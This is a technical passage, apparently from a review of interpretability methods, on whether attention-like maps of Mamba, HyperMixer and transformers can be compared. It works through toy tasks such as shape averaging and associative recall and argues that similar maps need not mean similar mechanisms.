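Even the first claim needs a qualification for long sequences, because Brunner and colleagues proved that other tables of weights would have given the same output. They point out that practical models often use long inputs, such as 512 tokens for question answering with BERT. At that length, each row of softmax weights can vary in at least 447 dimensions without changing the head's output. A large distance between a Mamba map and raw attention weights could therefore come partly from the component that doesn't affect the output, which effective attention removes. Toy tasks can avoid this difficulty if their sequences have fewer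 tokens than a head has coordinates.

### Equally good transformers with different attention

Two transformers can also solve the same task with attention patterns that differ in ways that change each head's output. In *Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that predict which brackets can come next in a string of nested brackets. They proved that a model can solve this task even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random. Ordinary training also produced very different solutions.

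A simple example makes this plausible. After the string "( [ ] {", the only closing bracket allowed is "}". Suppose an earlier layer has computed each bracket's nesting depth, and one head puts all its weight on the last unclosed bracket, with weights (0, 0, 0, 1). That head then reads "{", and the model predicts "}".

Another head spreads its weight evenly (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and uses different value vectors. An opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and a closing bracket contributes the negative of the vector for the bracket it closes. The two square brackets cancel, leaving a round bracket at depth 1 and a curly one at depth 2, and a later step only has to pick the deeper one. Both models answer correctly with different attention weights, so the task has no single true map, and a Mamba map that resembled the first table could not also resemble the second.

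In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) measured how often attention scores the right segment highest, using inputs where the right segment is known. Each input had nine segments, and only one, the foreground segment, determined the class. A small network scored the segments, a softmax turned the scores into weights, and a classifier received the weighted average. After training on 200 examples with three classes, the model had 100% accuracy but gave the foreground segment the highest score only about 67% of the time.

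The scoring network had learned to treat one of the three foreground classes as background. This made the weighted average for that class different from the averages for the other two, so the classifier could still tell all three apart. A linear scoring network could have picked the foreground segment every time, but training did not find one that did. In another version of the task, the classifier was powerful enough to succeed even when all the segments had equal weight, so a better scoring network would have helped little.

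Attention weights do carry some information. In an image captioning model, Pandey and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.54 between the weights and the location of the object the model was naming, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen patches. Training had included no object locations. A toy task's known interactions are still a better standard than a transformer's attention, so a comparison should measure both models' maps against those interactions as well as against each other.

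### Reading beyond a single head

Research on transformers also goes beyond reading one head's table at a time. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied why heads attend where they do. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attention weights show that heads at the last position read from "Sally", but not why they attend to that word.

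Kamath and colleagues wrote the query and the key as sums of interpretable features, which splits the attention score into a sum of products of feature pairs. The relevant heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the key side of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

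Getting this effect required changing 3% to 10% of the heads. When the attention patterns of the remaining heads were frozen, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Identical attention tables can thus come from different searches. Mamba's map can be split in a similar way, into the decay and the dot product of $B$ and $C$, so a comparison of mechanisms can include these factors as well as the final entries.

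Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, found evidence that what looks like one operation is often spread across several heads. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, whose features each move information through a weighted combination of the heads' tables of attention weights. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They describe these results as preliminary.

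Some of their features put positive weight on the current token and negative weight on the previous one. No softmax head can do this alone, but one head's contribution can subtract from another's. A negative entry in a Mamba map may therefore have a counterpart in a transformer, but only in a combination of heads, which a comparison with individual heads would miss.

### What a comparison should report

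Comparing a transformer with Mamba requires the same kind of map for both models. Hidden attention can be compared with raw attention weights, since both multiply the values that a layer mixes. A gradient map should be compared with the transformer's own gradient map. To compare contributions, one can use the method of Kobayashi and colleagues for the transformer and LaTIM for Mamba.

The comparison also needs signs and a numerical distance, and the choice of distance matters. The third row of the three-token matrix, (0.2, 0.8, −0.5), has a correlation of 0.95 with the attention weights of "sat" from the first section, (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). Correlation ignores a constant shift, so it stays high even though the first row subtracts token 3 and the second adds a little of it. The sum of the absolute differences does reflect this disagreement, since token 3 contributes 0.59 of the total of 0.76.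 For long sequences, it would be sensible to report the distance to effective attention as well as to the raw weights.

Summary numbers can reveal differences that are hard to see in a plot. Jiang and colleagues measured what share of the video tokens accounts for 80% of the total relevance score in a layer. The share averaged 10.9% in a transformer and 30.6% in a hybrid model, and within the hybrid, relevance was more concentrated in the attention layers than in the Mamba layers. Part of this difference may arise because the attention scores went through a softmax, which exaggerates large scores, while the Mamba scores did not.

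Jiang and colleagues also found that the ranking of tokens often changed considerably from one layer to the next, so the result of a comparison can depend on which layers one picks. The choice of maps within a layer also matters. One layer of the vision Mamba and one of DeiT-Tiny offer 384 × 3 = 1,152 pairs of maps, and someone looking for a similar pair will probably find one. Using a fixed rule to choose pairs, or reporting the distribution of distances over all of them, would prevent such selective comparisons.

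The distance between two models' maps is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose Mamba's maps differ from a transformer's by 0.55 on some scale. If two transformers trained from different seeds differ by 0.50, Mamba is almost as close to a transformer as another transformer is, but if they differ by only 0.10, Mamba isn't close. The same measurement on untrained models shows how much of the similarity comes from the architecture. If an untrained Mamba and an untrained transformer already differ by only 0.60, training has added little to the similarity.

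Another control is to compare Mamba's map of one sentence with the transformer's map of a different sentence. If these maps are as similar as the two models' maps of the same sentence, the similarity comes from the positions of the words rather than the words themselves.

### Current uses of the maps

Token pruning is the least demanding use of a map because it needs only a ranking, and the accuracy after pruning shows directly whether the ranking was good. When Jiang and colleagues pruned at every layer, the advantage they had found for the dot product of $B$ and $C$ over the exact entry shrank. Average accuracy was 61.98 with the dot product and 60.59 with the exact entry, compared with 61.97 without pruning. Keeping about a quarter of the tokens cut the language model's time to its first output from 4.65 to roughly 1.2 seconds.

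The model still uses the tokens that such a ranking discards. Jiang and colleagues ran the hybrid once on all tokens and once on only the tokens that ranked highest at a given layer, then compared the retained tokens' vectors at that layer. In one setting, the vectors differed by 45.2° in the hybrid and 22.2° in the transformer. The hybrid's retained tokens had evidently absorbed more from the other tokens during the full run than the transformer's had. A pruning score can therefore work well partly because the retained tokens already carry information from the discarded ones, even if the score doesn't accurately show where that information came from.

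In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared image models with records of where people looked in bird photographs, chest X-rays and images of faces. For the vision Mamba, they used maps from MambaLRP, the relevance method, rather than hidden attention. They set negative values to zero, because nothing in gaze corresponds to negative relevance, and rescaled each map to sum to one.

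On the X-rays, Mamba's maps had a similarity of 0.82 to a radiologist's gaze by one measure, the highest of any model, but a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps highlighted the right region but with the wrong intensities. However, the high similarity may not mean that the maps found the right region. If gaze were spread evenly over two thirds of a picture, a map spread evenly over the whole picture would score 0.81 on the same measure while containing no information about where to look. Scoring such a map on the X-rays would give a baseline for judging the 0.82.

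In the same study, Stefani and colleagues compared Mamba's maps with a transformer's and found correlations of 0.16 on birds, −0.003 on X-rays and −0.03 on faces. They take this as evidence that Mamba follows a "fundamentally different visual logic". That conclusion requires maps that accurately reflect how both models work, and the maps came from different methods. Mamba's came from MambaLRP, while the transformer's combined attention with gradients. Maps from different methods can still correlate well. The convolutional network's maps came from a third method and had a correlation of 0.74 with the transformer's on birds. But those two methods produce fairly coarse maps, whereas MambaLRP's consist of scattered points, which by itself could lower a pixel-by-pixel correlation.

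*Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) uses hidden attention to interpret PUMBA, a model that scores how plausibly two proteins fit together. PUMBA replaces the vision transformer in an earlier model, PIsToN, with a vision Mamba. Its inputs are images of the protein surfaces that show properties such as charge and hydropathy (how strongly a region repels or attracts water). Shirali and Narasimhan averaged the hidden attention maps over heads and layers, converted the result to z-scores and marked the high-scoring regions. The stated threshold, a z-score of at least −1.96, is presumably a misprint for 1.96, because −1.96 would keep about 97.5% of a normal distribution.

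Shirali and Narasimhan illustrate the method with one protein complex. Both PUMBA and PIsToN gave the most attention to hydropathy, and the residues that PUMBA's map highlighted were mostly water-repelling. A useful ranking is enough to suggest which residues a biologist might examine first. But Shirali and Narasimhan also conclude that PUMBA focused on the same features as PIsToN when classifying complexes. Agreement between two averaged maps on one complex is weak evidence for that claim about how the model reaches its decision. A direct test would replace the hydropathy image with a neutral one and measure the change in the score, over many complexes and in both models.

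## The shape-averaging task: HyperMixer, MLP-Mixer and attention compared

The claim that HyperMixer learns an attention-like function comes from a toy task, a small synthetic problem where we know in advance which positions must exchange information. Fleuret used the task in a 2019 lecture, *Attention Mechanisms*, to show what an attention layer adds to a convolutional network. Mai and colleagues, including Fleuret, then used it to compare HyperMixer and MLP-Mixer with attention.

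### Averaging the heights of paired shapes

Each input is a signal of 100 numbers, called samples, which serve as the tokens. The signal traces two triangles and two rectangles on a flat background, with random places and heights. The target has the same four shapes in the same places, but each shape takes the mean height of the two shapes of its type. If the rectangles have heights 4 and 20 and the triangles 6 and 10, the target has rectangles of height 12 and triangles of height 8. In the public code for the task, heights range from 1 to 25 and widths from 5 to 11 samples, the shapes never overlap, and every sample contains a little random noise.

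To give a rectangle the correct height, a network needs the height of the other rectangle, which may be 80 samples away, and has to ignore the triangles. Fleuret first tried five convolutional layers with filters five samples wide. Each layer moves information at most two samples in either direction, so no output can depend on an input more than 10 samples away. The error stayed high, although the network sometimes moved the heights towards their mean when the two shapes of a pair were close. Replacing the middle convolution with a single attention head reduced the error to about zero and the number of parameters from 62,337 to 54,081.

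Fleuret also plotted the true attention weights. Rectangles attended to rectangles and triangles to triangles, with the weights concentrated at the edges of the rectangles and on the slopes of the triangles.

There is a plausible reason for the edges. A head that spread its weight evenly over all rectangle samples would give a wide rectangle more influence than a narrow one. With a rectangle of height 4 and width 5 and another of height 20 and width 11, the weighted average would be $(5\times4+11\times20)/16=15$ instead of 12. Every rectangle has two edges whatever its width, so a head that attends to edges can weight both rectangles equally. (This doesn't fully explain the triangles, since a wide triangle has longer slopes.)

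### Three mixing layers and a control

Mai and colleagues kept the overall design of two convolutions of width 5, one mixing layer, and two more convolutions of width 5. The mixing layer was attention, HyperMixer or MLP-Mixer. In a control model called "None", they replaced the mixing layer with another convolution. They trained each model on different numbers of examples and measured the mean squared error on test signals.

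The control failed, but the other three models solved the task when they had enough data. HyperMixer and attention reached about the same error with 100,000 training examples, though HyperMixer needed somewhat less data to get there. MLP-Mixer needed 5 to 10 times as many examples to perform as well as the other two. Mai and colleagues had expected this because MLP-Mixer's weights belong to fixed positions, so it has to learn to recognise each shape separately in every position.

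They then computed whole-network gradient maps for models trained on 25,000 examples. The signal has one number per position, so each map entry is a single derivative, and there is no block of channel derivatives to reduce to one number.

The appendix of the paper describes the layout of these maps inconsistently. It assigns the derivatives of output *i* to column *i*, but then treats entry (*i*, *j*) as the dependence of output *i* on input *j*, which would put them in row *i*. Here, as in the earlier sections, rows are outputs and columns are inputs:

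$$G_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The choice has little effect on how the maps look because the task is symmetric, so the two rectangles should depend on each other equally.

Large entries in the HyperMixer and attention maps linked positions in shapes of the same kind. MLP-Mixer's map had a similar pattern, but the links were weak, and the control couldn't attend to the right parts of the signal. Mai and colleagues concluded from the similarity between the HyperMixer and attention maps that HyperMixer "indeed learns an attention-like function".

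Mai and colleagues drew the attention model's gradient map beside its true attention weights, so a reader can see how well the method recovers attention weights in a model that has them. They then compared HyperMixer's gradient map with the attention model's gradient map, so both maps show the same quantity.

If the control's substitute convolution has width 5 like the others, every entry more than 10 places from the diagonal of the control's map must be zero. The surrounding convolutions therefore can't produce the long-range links in the other maps by themselves, so those links must pass through the mixing layer.

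### Why any good solution has this map

The argument from the maps to the conclusion can be written in three lines:

1. The gradient maps of HyperMixer and attention look alike.
2. Layers with similar maps compute in a similar way.
3. So HyperMixer has learned an attention-like function.

Inferring similar computation from similar maps is the weakest step, because every network that solves this task has the same map at the level of whole shapes.

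To see this, keep the places and widths of the shapes fixed and vary only their heights. Call the rectangles A and B, with heights $h_A$ and $h_B$. Inside rectangle A, the target is

$$y_i=\tfrac12\left(h_A+h_B\right)$$

so its derivative is 1/2 with respect to each rectangle's height and 0 with respect to each triangle's. The same reasoning for the other shapes gives the full table:

| Output height | rectangle A | rectangle B | triangle A | triangle B |
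| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rectangle A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| rectangle B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| triangle A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| triangle B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A network that outputs the right heights for all inputs has these derivatives too. The chain rule connects them to the gradient map. Raising $h_B$ by a small amount raises every sample inside rectangle B by that amount, so

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,B}G_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_B}=\frac12$$

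for every position *i* in rectangle A. Over a triangle, the corresponding sum, with each sample weighted by how far up the slope it lies, is zero.

The derivation uses only the target and does not involve attention. An ordinary program that measured the four heights, averaged them in pairs and redrew the shapes would satisfy the same equations. Once we know HyperMixer and attention both have low error, we can predict that both maps will link rectangles to rectangles and triangles to triangles.

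Fleuret tried a second task with the same kinds of shapes, in which the target averages the two leftmost shapes with each other and the two rightmost with each other, whatever their kind. The attention model did almost as badly on this as the convolutional network had done on the original task, because attention by itself ignores position. Fleuret fixed this by adding channels that encode each position in binary. The true attention weights then linked the two leftmost shapes and the two rightmost ones, though less strongly than they had linked shapes of the same kind in the original task. The new rule changed the attention pattern even though the type of mixing layer stayed the same.

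The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies gradient maps in line with this argument. It separates functional measures, which compare how models behave, from representational measures, which compare their internal activations. It lists the similarity of saliency maps as a functional measure, and notes that functionally similar models may use dissimilar representations.

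### The same map from uniform mixing

A solution can also have the required map without any attention-like weights. Fleuret mentions that averaging each channel over the whole signal might solve the original task. For the rectangles, such a network could work as follows.

The convolutions before the mixing layer fill one channel with zeros except at the right edge of each rectangle, where they put the rectangle's height. The mixing layer adds up this channel over all 100 positions, halves the sum and sends the result, $m$, to every position. With heights 4 and 20, every position receives 12, including those in the triangles and the background. A skip connection around the mixing layer preserves a second channel, $r_i$, which is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The later convolutions then compute

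$$y_i=\text{ReLU}\left(m-100\,(1-r_i)\right)$$

which gives 12 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Another pair of channels can handle the triangles.

In this network, the mixing layer's operator map for the height channel has the value 1/2 in every entry, for every signal, and the layer never compares two positions. The whole-network gradient map still has strong links between the rectangles and none between a rectangle and a triangle. This selectivity comes from the convolutions alone, since those before the mixing layer determine which samples enter the channel and those after it determine which positions use the result.

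HyperMixer may not work this way, but the construction shows that the gradient map cannot rule out the possibility, even though the control proves that the long-range links pass through the mixing layer.

MLP-Mixer is a real example of the same problem. Mai and colleagues write that it can learn similar patterns with enough training data, even though its mixing matrices are fixed. If a similar map were enough to establish an attention-like mechanism, a well-trained MLP-Mixer would have one too, and the conclusion would not be specific to HyperMixer.

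### Individual samples and the blur from convolutions

The task determines how the output responds to changes in height, but not how it responds to each individual sample. A row of the map has 100 entries, and the four heights give only four equations for them. (Moving or widening a triangle slightly gives a few more.) If rectangle B is five samples wide, its entries in a row for rectangle A could be any of these:

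| Entries over rectangle B | Sum |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 10, −9.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

All three give the correct output whenever the top of the rectangle is perfectly flat. Anders and colleagues showed more generally that data determine a model's gradient only in the directions in which the data vary.

The public code restricts this freedom a little by adding noise, a random number between −0.15 and 0.15, to every sample, so the signals vary slightly in all 100 directions. The noise has variance $0.3^2/12=0.0075$ and increases the expected squared error at output *i* by about $0.0075\sum_j G_{ij}^2$. For the entries 10 and −9.5, the increase is 1.4, which is large enough to steer training away from such a solution. Reading the height from a single sample adds only 0.0019, and spreading the 0.5 evenly over five samples adds 0.0004. The difference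 between these last two is so small that it has very little effect on which one training produces.

Training constrains a classifier's gradients even less. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the gradients of those scores arbitrarily without changing the loss, because the softmax output stays the same when all the scores shift equally. The shape task has no softmax at its output, so it constrains the gradients more than an image classification task would.

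The map could provide evidence only where low error doesn't determine it. Low error guarantees that HyperMixer links rectangles to rectangles, but not that it depends mainly on their edges, as Fleuret found for attention weights. If the two models' maps agreed sample by sample within each shape, this would suggest they had learned to measure heights from the same features. Even then, the agreement might come from the convolutions, which have the same design in both models.

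Whole-network maps are least reliable at this scale. Two convolutions of width 5 extend each position's reach by four samples on either side. A single link in the mixing layer from position 60 to position 20 can therefore make outputs 16 to 24 depend on inputs 56 to 64, which fills a block of 81 entries in the map. The shapes are only 5 to 11 samples wide, so a layer that links only the edges of rectangles could produce a filled block, as could one that links whole rectangles.

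Mai and colleagues also compared the maps by eye. They describe them as similar but report no measure of the distance between them. A visual comparison is enough to show whether the rectangles are linked, which low error already implies, but it's a poor way to detect differences within a shape.

### MLP-Mixer's faint map

All the maps came from models trained on 25,000 examples, but those models hadn't learned the task equally well. MLP-Mixer needs 5 to 10 times as much data as the others, so it performed about as well as they do with 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

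A model with a higher error can be expected to have fainter links, whatever its mechanism. Consider a network that uses its own rectangle's height correctly but gives the other rectangle's height a weight $a$ instead of 1/2:

$$y_i=\tfrac12h_A+a\,h_B+c$$

The constant $c$ makes the output correct on average, so the mean squared error is $(\tfrac12-a)^2$ times the variance of the heights. That variance is 48 if the heights are spread evenly between 1 and 25.

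| Weight on the other rectangle | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0 | 12 |

In this simple model, the strength of the link and the error measure the same thing. Mai and colleagues took MLP-Mixer's faint map as confirmation that it needs much more data to learn strong connections. That reading is reasonable, but it means the map mostly repeats what the error curve had already shown. The map gives no reason to think that MLP-Mixer, after equally successful training, would have a different kind of map from HyperMixer's.

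Unequal error rates also complicate other ways of comparing models. Two classifiers with error rates of 2% and 10% must disagree on between 8% and 12% of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe a corrected score that measures where the observed disagreement falls between these limits. A difference between HyperMixer's and MLP-Mixer's maps needs a similar correction for the models' unequal errors before it can be attributed to their layers.

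### What "attention-like function" can mean

Mai and colleagues could reply that they claimed only an attention-like function, meaning a relation between inputs and outputs. The evidence supports that reading of their claim. Like the attention model, HyperMixer learned to make each shape depend on the distant shape of the same kind and to ignore the others, and it did so about as accurately.

Other parts of the paper fit this modest reading. Mai and colleagues point out in an appendix that attention applies its nonlinearity to the scores, one for each pair of positions. HyperMixer applies its nonlinearity to the hidden units after each has summed information from all positions, so it never needs to compute pairwise scores. They also call HyperMixer conceptually different from linear attention. They evidently didn't believe that HyperMixer and attention carry out the same steps.

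However, if the claim is only about inputs and outputs, as in the modest reading, then the test error had already established most of it, and the maps are more an illustration than further evidence.

The paper attributes HyperMixer's success on language tasks to its ability to approximate an attention-like function. The shape task contains no language, so it can't directly support that explanation. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, HyperMixer had a mean validation accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 67.3% for a transformer of about the same size. Imitating attention can't by itself explain why HyperMixer scored about ten points higher than a model that uses attention. Mai and colleagues suspect that the gap is due to QNLI's relatively small training set.

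Their ablations better support a narrower claim, that mixing weights that depend on the tokens help HyperMixer on tasks that require relating words in two sentences. In one ablation, every position used the same learned vector as its row of the mixing matrices, instead of a row generated from its token. Such a layer adds up all positions and sends the same result to each, like the uniform mixing described above. Its accuracy on QNLI was 65.9%, more than 11 points below HyperMixer's. On SNLI, where a model judges how two sentences relate, it scored 74.3% against HyperMixer's 81.6%. On SST, which asks whether a single sentence is positive or negative, the two differed by less than a point, and a model with no mixing layer did about as well. Attention also uses mixing weights that depend on the tokens, and accuracy tests the value of this property more directly than a gradient map does.

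### A better experiment

The shape task could still be a good test of whether HyperMixer's mixing resembles attention's. The models should first be trained to the same error, which might take 25,000 examples for HyperMixer and attention and 125,000 to 250,000 for MLP-Mixer. Training several attention models from different random seeds would show how far they differ from each other, which is a baseline for the distance between attention and HyperMixer.

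The comparison should also include the layer with one shared vector for all positions, in a network with a skip connection. Mai and colleagues tested this layer only on language. If the layer solved the shape task and its whole-network map looked like attention's, that would directly show that the map doesn't depend on attention-like weights.

Next, the maps should describe the mixing layer alone. They could be gradient maps of that layer, or attention's weights and HyperMixer's exact operator map. Either choice avoids the blur from the convolutions. But a layer has many channels, so the experimenter has to combine the channels the same way for every model.

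The signal has 100 positions, but the head in Fleuret's network has only 64 channels. By the bound of Brunner and colleagues, each row of attention weights can therefore change along at least 35 dimensions without affecting the head's output. For this reason, the experimenter should measure the distance to effective attention as well as to the raw weights, and average it over many test signals.

Swapping shapes would then test whether the layer's links follow the content of the signal. Take a signal with rectangles centred at positions 10 and 60 and triangles at 35 and 85, and exchange the two middle shapes, so that the second rectangle is now at 35. In every model that solves the task, the whole-network map has to change in the same way, with the link from the rectangle at 10 moving from position 60 to position 35. The maps of the mixing layers don't have to agree:

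| Mixing layer | Whole-network link after the swap | The layer's own map after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention with weights on matching shapes | Moves to position 35 | Moves to position 35 |
| Uniform mixing | Moves to position 35 | Stays uniform |
| HyperMixer | Moves to position 35 | Not known in advance |

If the links in HyperMixer's map moved the way attention's do, that would be much better evidence for an attention-like mechanism than the original comparison. If the links stayed nearly the same, HyperMixer would have solved the task by collecting and redistributing the heights.

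Unusual signals could distinguish these possibilities without any map. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on one set of inputs because those inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences. For example, if a signal had three rectangles, of heights 4, 12 and 20, an attention head that weights them equally would produce their mean, 12, whereas the uniform network described above would add the heights and halve the sum, producing 18.

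## Copying and recall tasks: when similar maps come from different mechanisms

In a copying task, a model reads a string and has to repeat it. In associative recall, it reads a series of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to return that key's value. After "dog red cat blue owl green cat", for example, the right answer is "blue". Both tasks determine which earlier token must supply the answer, which makes them appealing tests for pseudo-attention maps. However, information can take more than one route from that token to the output, and a map can look quite different depending on the route.

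### The induction mechanism

Transformers usually solve recall in two steps, a mechanism called induction. In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the token just before it, so the vector at "blue" also records that "cat" came before. In the second layer, another head, called an induction head, attends from the final "cat" to a position preceded by "cat", finds "blue" and copies it. Copying can work the same way, since each copied token can be used to look up the token that followed it in the source.

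If we number the seven tokens from left to right, each attention table has one entry that matters for the answer. In the first layer, it is row 4, column 3, where "blue" reads from the earlier "cat". In the second, it is row 7, column 4, where the final "cat" reads from "blue". The match between the two occurrences of "cat" determines the answer, but neither table has to link them directly.

### Scoring maps against a diagonal

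Pitorro and Treviso used a copying task to compare LaTIM's contribution maps with hidden attention. They trained eight-layer Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 13 million parameters to repeat strings of 50 tokens after a separator. The links from the copy back to the source should form a diagonal in the map, so they counted entries on three neighbouring diagonals as correct and all others as wrong.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct entry is larger than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is stricter because it drops sharply when wrong entries are among the largest.

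| Map | Mamba, AUC | Mamba, average precision | Mamba-2, AUC | Mamba-2, average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI scoring | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |

LaTIM's lead is large for Mamba-2 and small for Mamba. MambaLRP has a below-chance AUC, but it traces a prediction back through the whole network, so its output isn't really a map of the layer that copies.

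Pitorro and Treviso call this a test of faithfulness, which assumes that the models actually copy along those three diagonals. They justify the three diagonals partly from the maps themselves, which had a pattern centred around the diagonal instead of a direct link from each token to its copy. They also took the maps from the layer where they had seen copying (layer 4 in Mamba and layer 3 in Mamba-2). The test is circular, so a map that accurately shows some other route gets a low score.

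Mamba's short convolution could easily create such a route. Suppose the model has just read token 10 of the copy and has to produce token 11. If we align each copied token with the same token in the source, source token 11 is one place off the main diagonal and counts as correct. But the convolution may already have combined tokens 10 and 11 at position 12. The state space layer then reads from position 12, which is two places off the diagonal, so an accurate hidden attention map scores lower for showing this link. LaTIM traces the content of position 12 back through the convolution to tokens 10 and 11, which both count as correct. Some of LaTIM's lead could come from this difference, even if hidden attention describes the state space layer perfectly.

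Repeated tokens could cause a similar problem. The models had a vocabulary of 32, so every 50-token string contains repeats. If a token occurs at positions 8 and 31, a layer that matches single tokens might read from the tokens after both occurrences, leaving a later layer to select between them. A faithful map of the earlier layer would have a strong link far from the diagonal.

The scores are still useful for finding where copied content came from, since LaTIM evidently does this better. Testing whether a map is faithful to the mechanism requires knowing the mechanism independently of the map.

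### Where each architecture stores the pair

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, found the mechanism by changing the models' internal vectors instead of plotting maps. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures on associative recall, with 32 key-value pairs per sequence. The architectures included attention, Mamba, DeltaNet and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

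For each model, they replaced the key that mattered with another token, so that the sequence no longer contained the information needed to answer. They then ran the model on this corrupted sequence but put back the original vector at a single position, between the first and second layers. If the right answer returned, the vector at that position must have contained the missing information. The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with 256 channels:

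| Architecture | Original sequence | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

With attention and Based, restoring the vector at the value was enough to bring back the effect. After the first layer, the vector at "blue" carries the information that it belongs to "cat", as induction requires. With Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring the vector at the value did nothing, but restoring the one at the final query brought back the whole effect. In these two models, the first layer had already retrieved the answer, so the second wasn't needed.

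Single-layer models confirmed this. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, higher than the two-layer version's 91.25%, while one-layer attention and Based failed to learn the task. The accuracy of the two-layer models alone would not have shown this difference.

Mamba can join key and value and then retrieve the pair in one layer because of its short convolution. When Arora and colleagues shortened the filter from its default four tokens to one, or removed it, Mamba failed to learn recall, but a filter of two tokens was enough. They then restored vectors at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance, the convolution in the first layer had moved the key to the position of the *next* key. In the example, it brings "cat" and "blue" together at "owl", and the final "cat" then reads from "owl". Arora and colleagues count this as induction too,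 since the model still joins key and value before retrieving the pair, although a different component joins them.

A fixed filter is less useful when the distance between key and value varies. Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task, Associative Treecall, from strings generated by a random grammar. The model must name a symbol's parent in the grammatical tree, which may be several tokens away. They compare this to completing "The chicken was eaten by" after "John had chicken and Mary had pork". Mamba learned the task even without its convolution, scoring 93.4% with 256 channels, slightly more than Based's 92.2%. On this task, restoring the vector at the value recovered most of the performance, so this Mamba had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's.

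Mamba thus used one mechanism for recall, and Mamba without its convolution used another for the tree task. A model's architecture or good performance isn't enough to determine how it works.

### What maps of these models would contain

Arora and colleagues did not plot hidden attention, but their results imply where its main links should be. Each row of this table refers to the layer that retrieves the answer in "dog red cat blue owl green cat":

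| Model | Retrieving layer | The final "cat" reads from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Second | "blue" |
| Based | Second | "blue" |
| Mamba, two-token filter | First | "blue" |
| Mamba, four-token filter | First | "owl" in most of the models |

The third row follows from the filter's length. A two-token filter can move "cat" only as far as "blue", so a model that retrieves the pair in one layer has to read it at "blue".

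The second-layer maps of the transformer and Based should look alike, in this case because the layers use a similar mechanism. Even their first layers do nearly the same job, since a transformer head that always attends to the preceding token acts much like a fixed filter. The transformer needs positional information to attend to that token, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62% when Arora and colleagues removed the position embeddings.

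Mamba with a two-token filter should have the same link as the transformer's second layer. In the transformer, the first layer stores the key at "blue" and the second layer finds it, whereas Mamba's convolution stores the key there within the same layer. Comparing only these two tables would show a good match between a one-layer mechanism and half of a two-layer one. Wen and colleagues' bracket models showed the opposite problem, with transformers solving the same task using different attention patterns.

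With the default filter, hidden attention would link the final "cat" to "owl", which is unrelated to the question. The model answers correctly and the map accurately shows the position the layer reads from, but a reader might take the link for noise or a mistake.

Maps that cover more of the block would show the link pointing to different tokens. The map of Wolf and colleagues would trace the link back from "owl" to "blue" in channels that carry the value, and to the earlier "cat" in channels that carry the key. If the block's final linear layer passes on only the value, LaTIM's map would show a link to "blue" but not to the earlier "cat".

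Yet the earlier "cat" determined which pair the model retrieved, through the key-like factor $\bar B$. All three of these maps hold $\bar B$ fixed, but a gradient map does not. The right map therefore depends on whether the question is which position the layer reads from, which token supplied the content, or which tokens controlled the choice.

A sensible-looking link can also appear in a model that fails. Without the convolution, a state space layer could still match the final "cat" with the earlier one, because the two tokens are identical. The map would have a clear link between them, but the vector at the earlier "cat" contains no information about "blue". (Whether the failed models of Arora and colleagues had such a link is unknown.)

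### Mamba's recall as hashing

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* starts from a theory of the mechanism and derives the map from it. The theory describes a simplified one-layer Mamba without a gate, decay or nonlinearities. A two-token filter places each token next to its predecessor, the predecessor acts as the key, and the current token acts as both value and query. If every token is a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the output is

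$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\langle x_{j-1},x_i\rangle\,x_j$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. The weight of token *j* is therefore 1 if the token before it is the same as token *i*, and 0 otherwise. For the final "cat" in the example, only "blue" gets a weight of 1. This is also the ideal pattern for a transformer's induction head.

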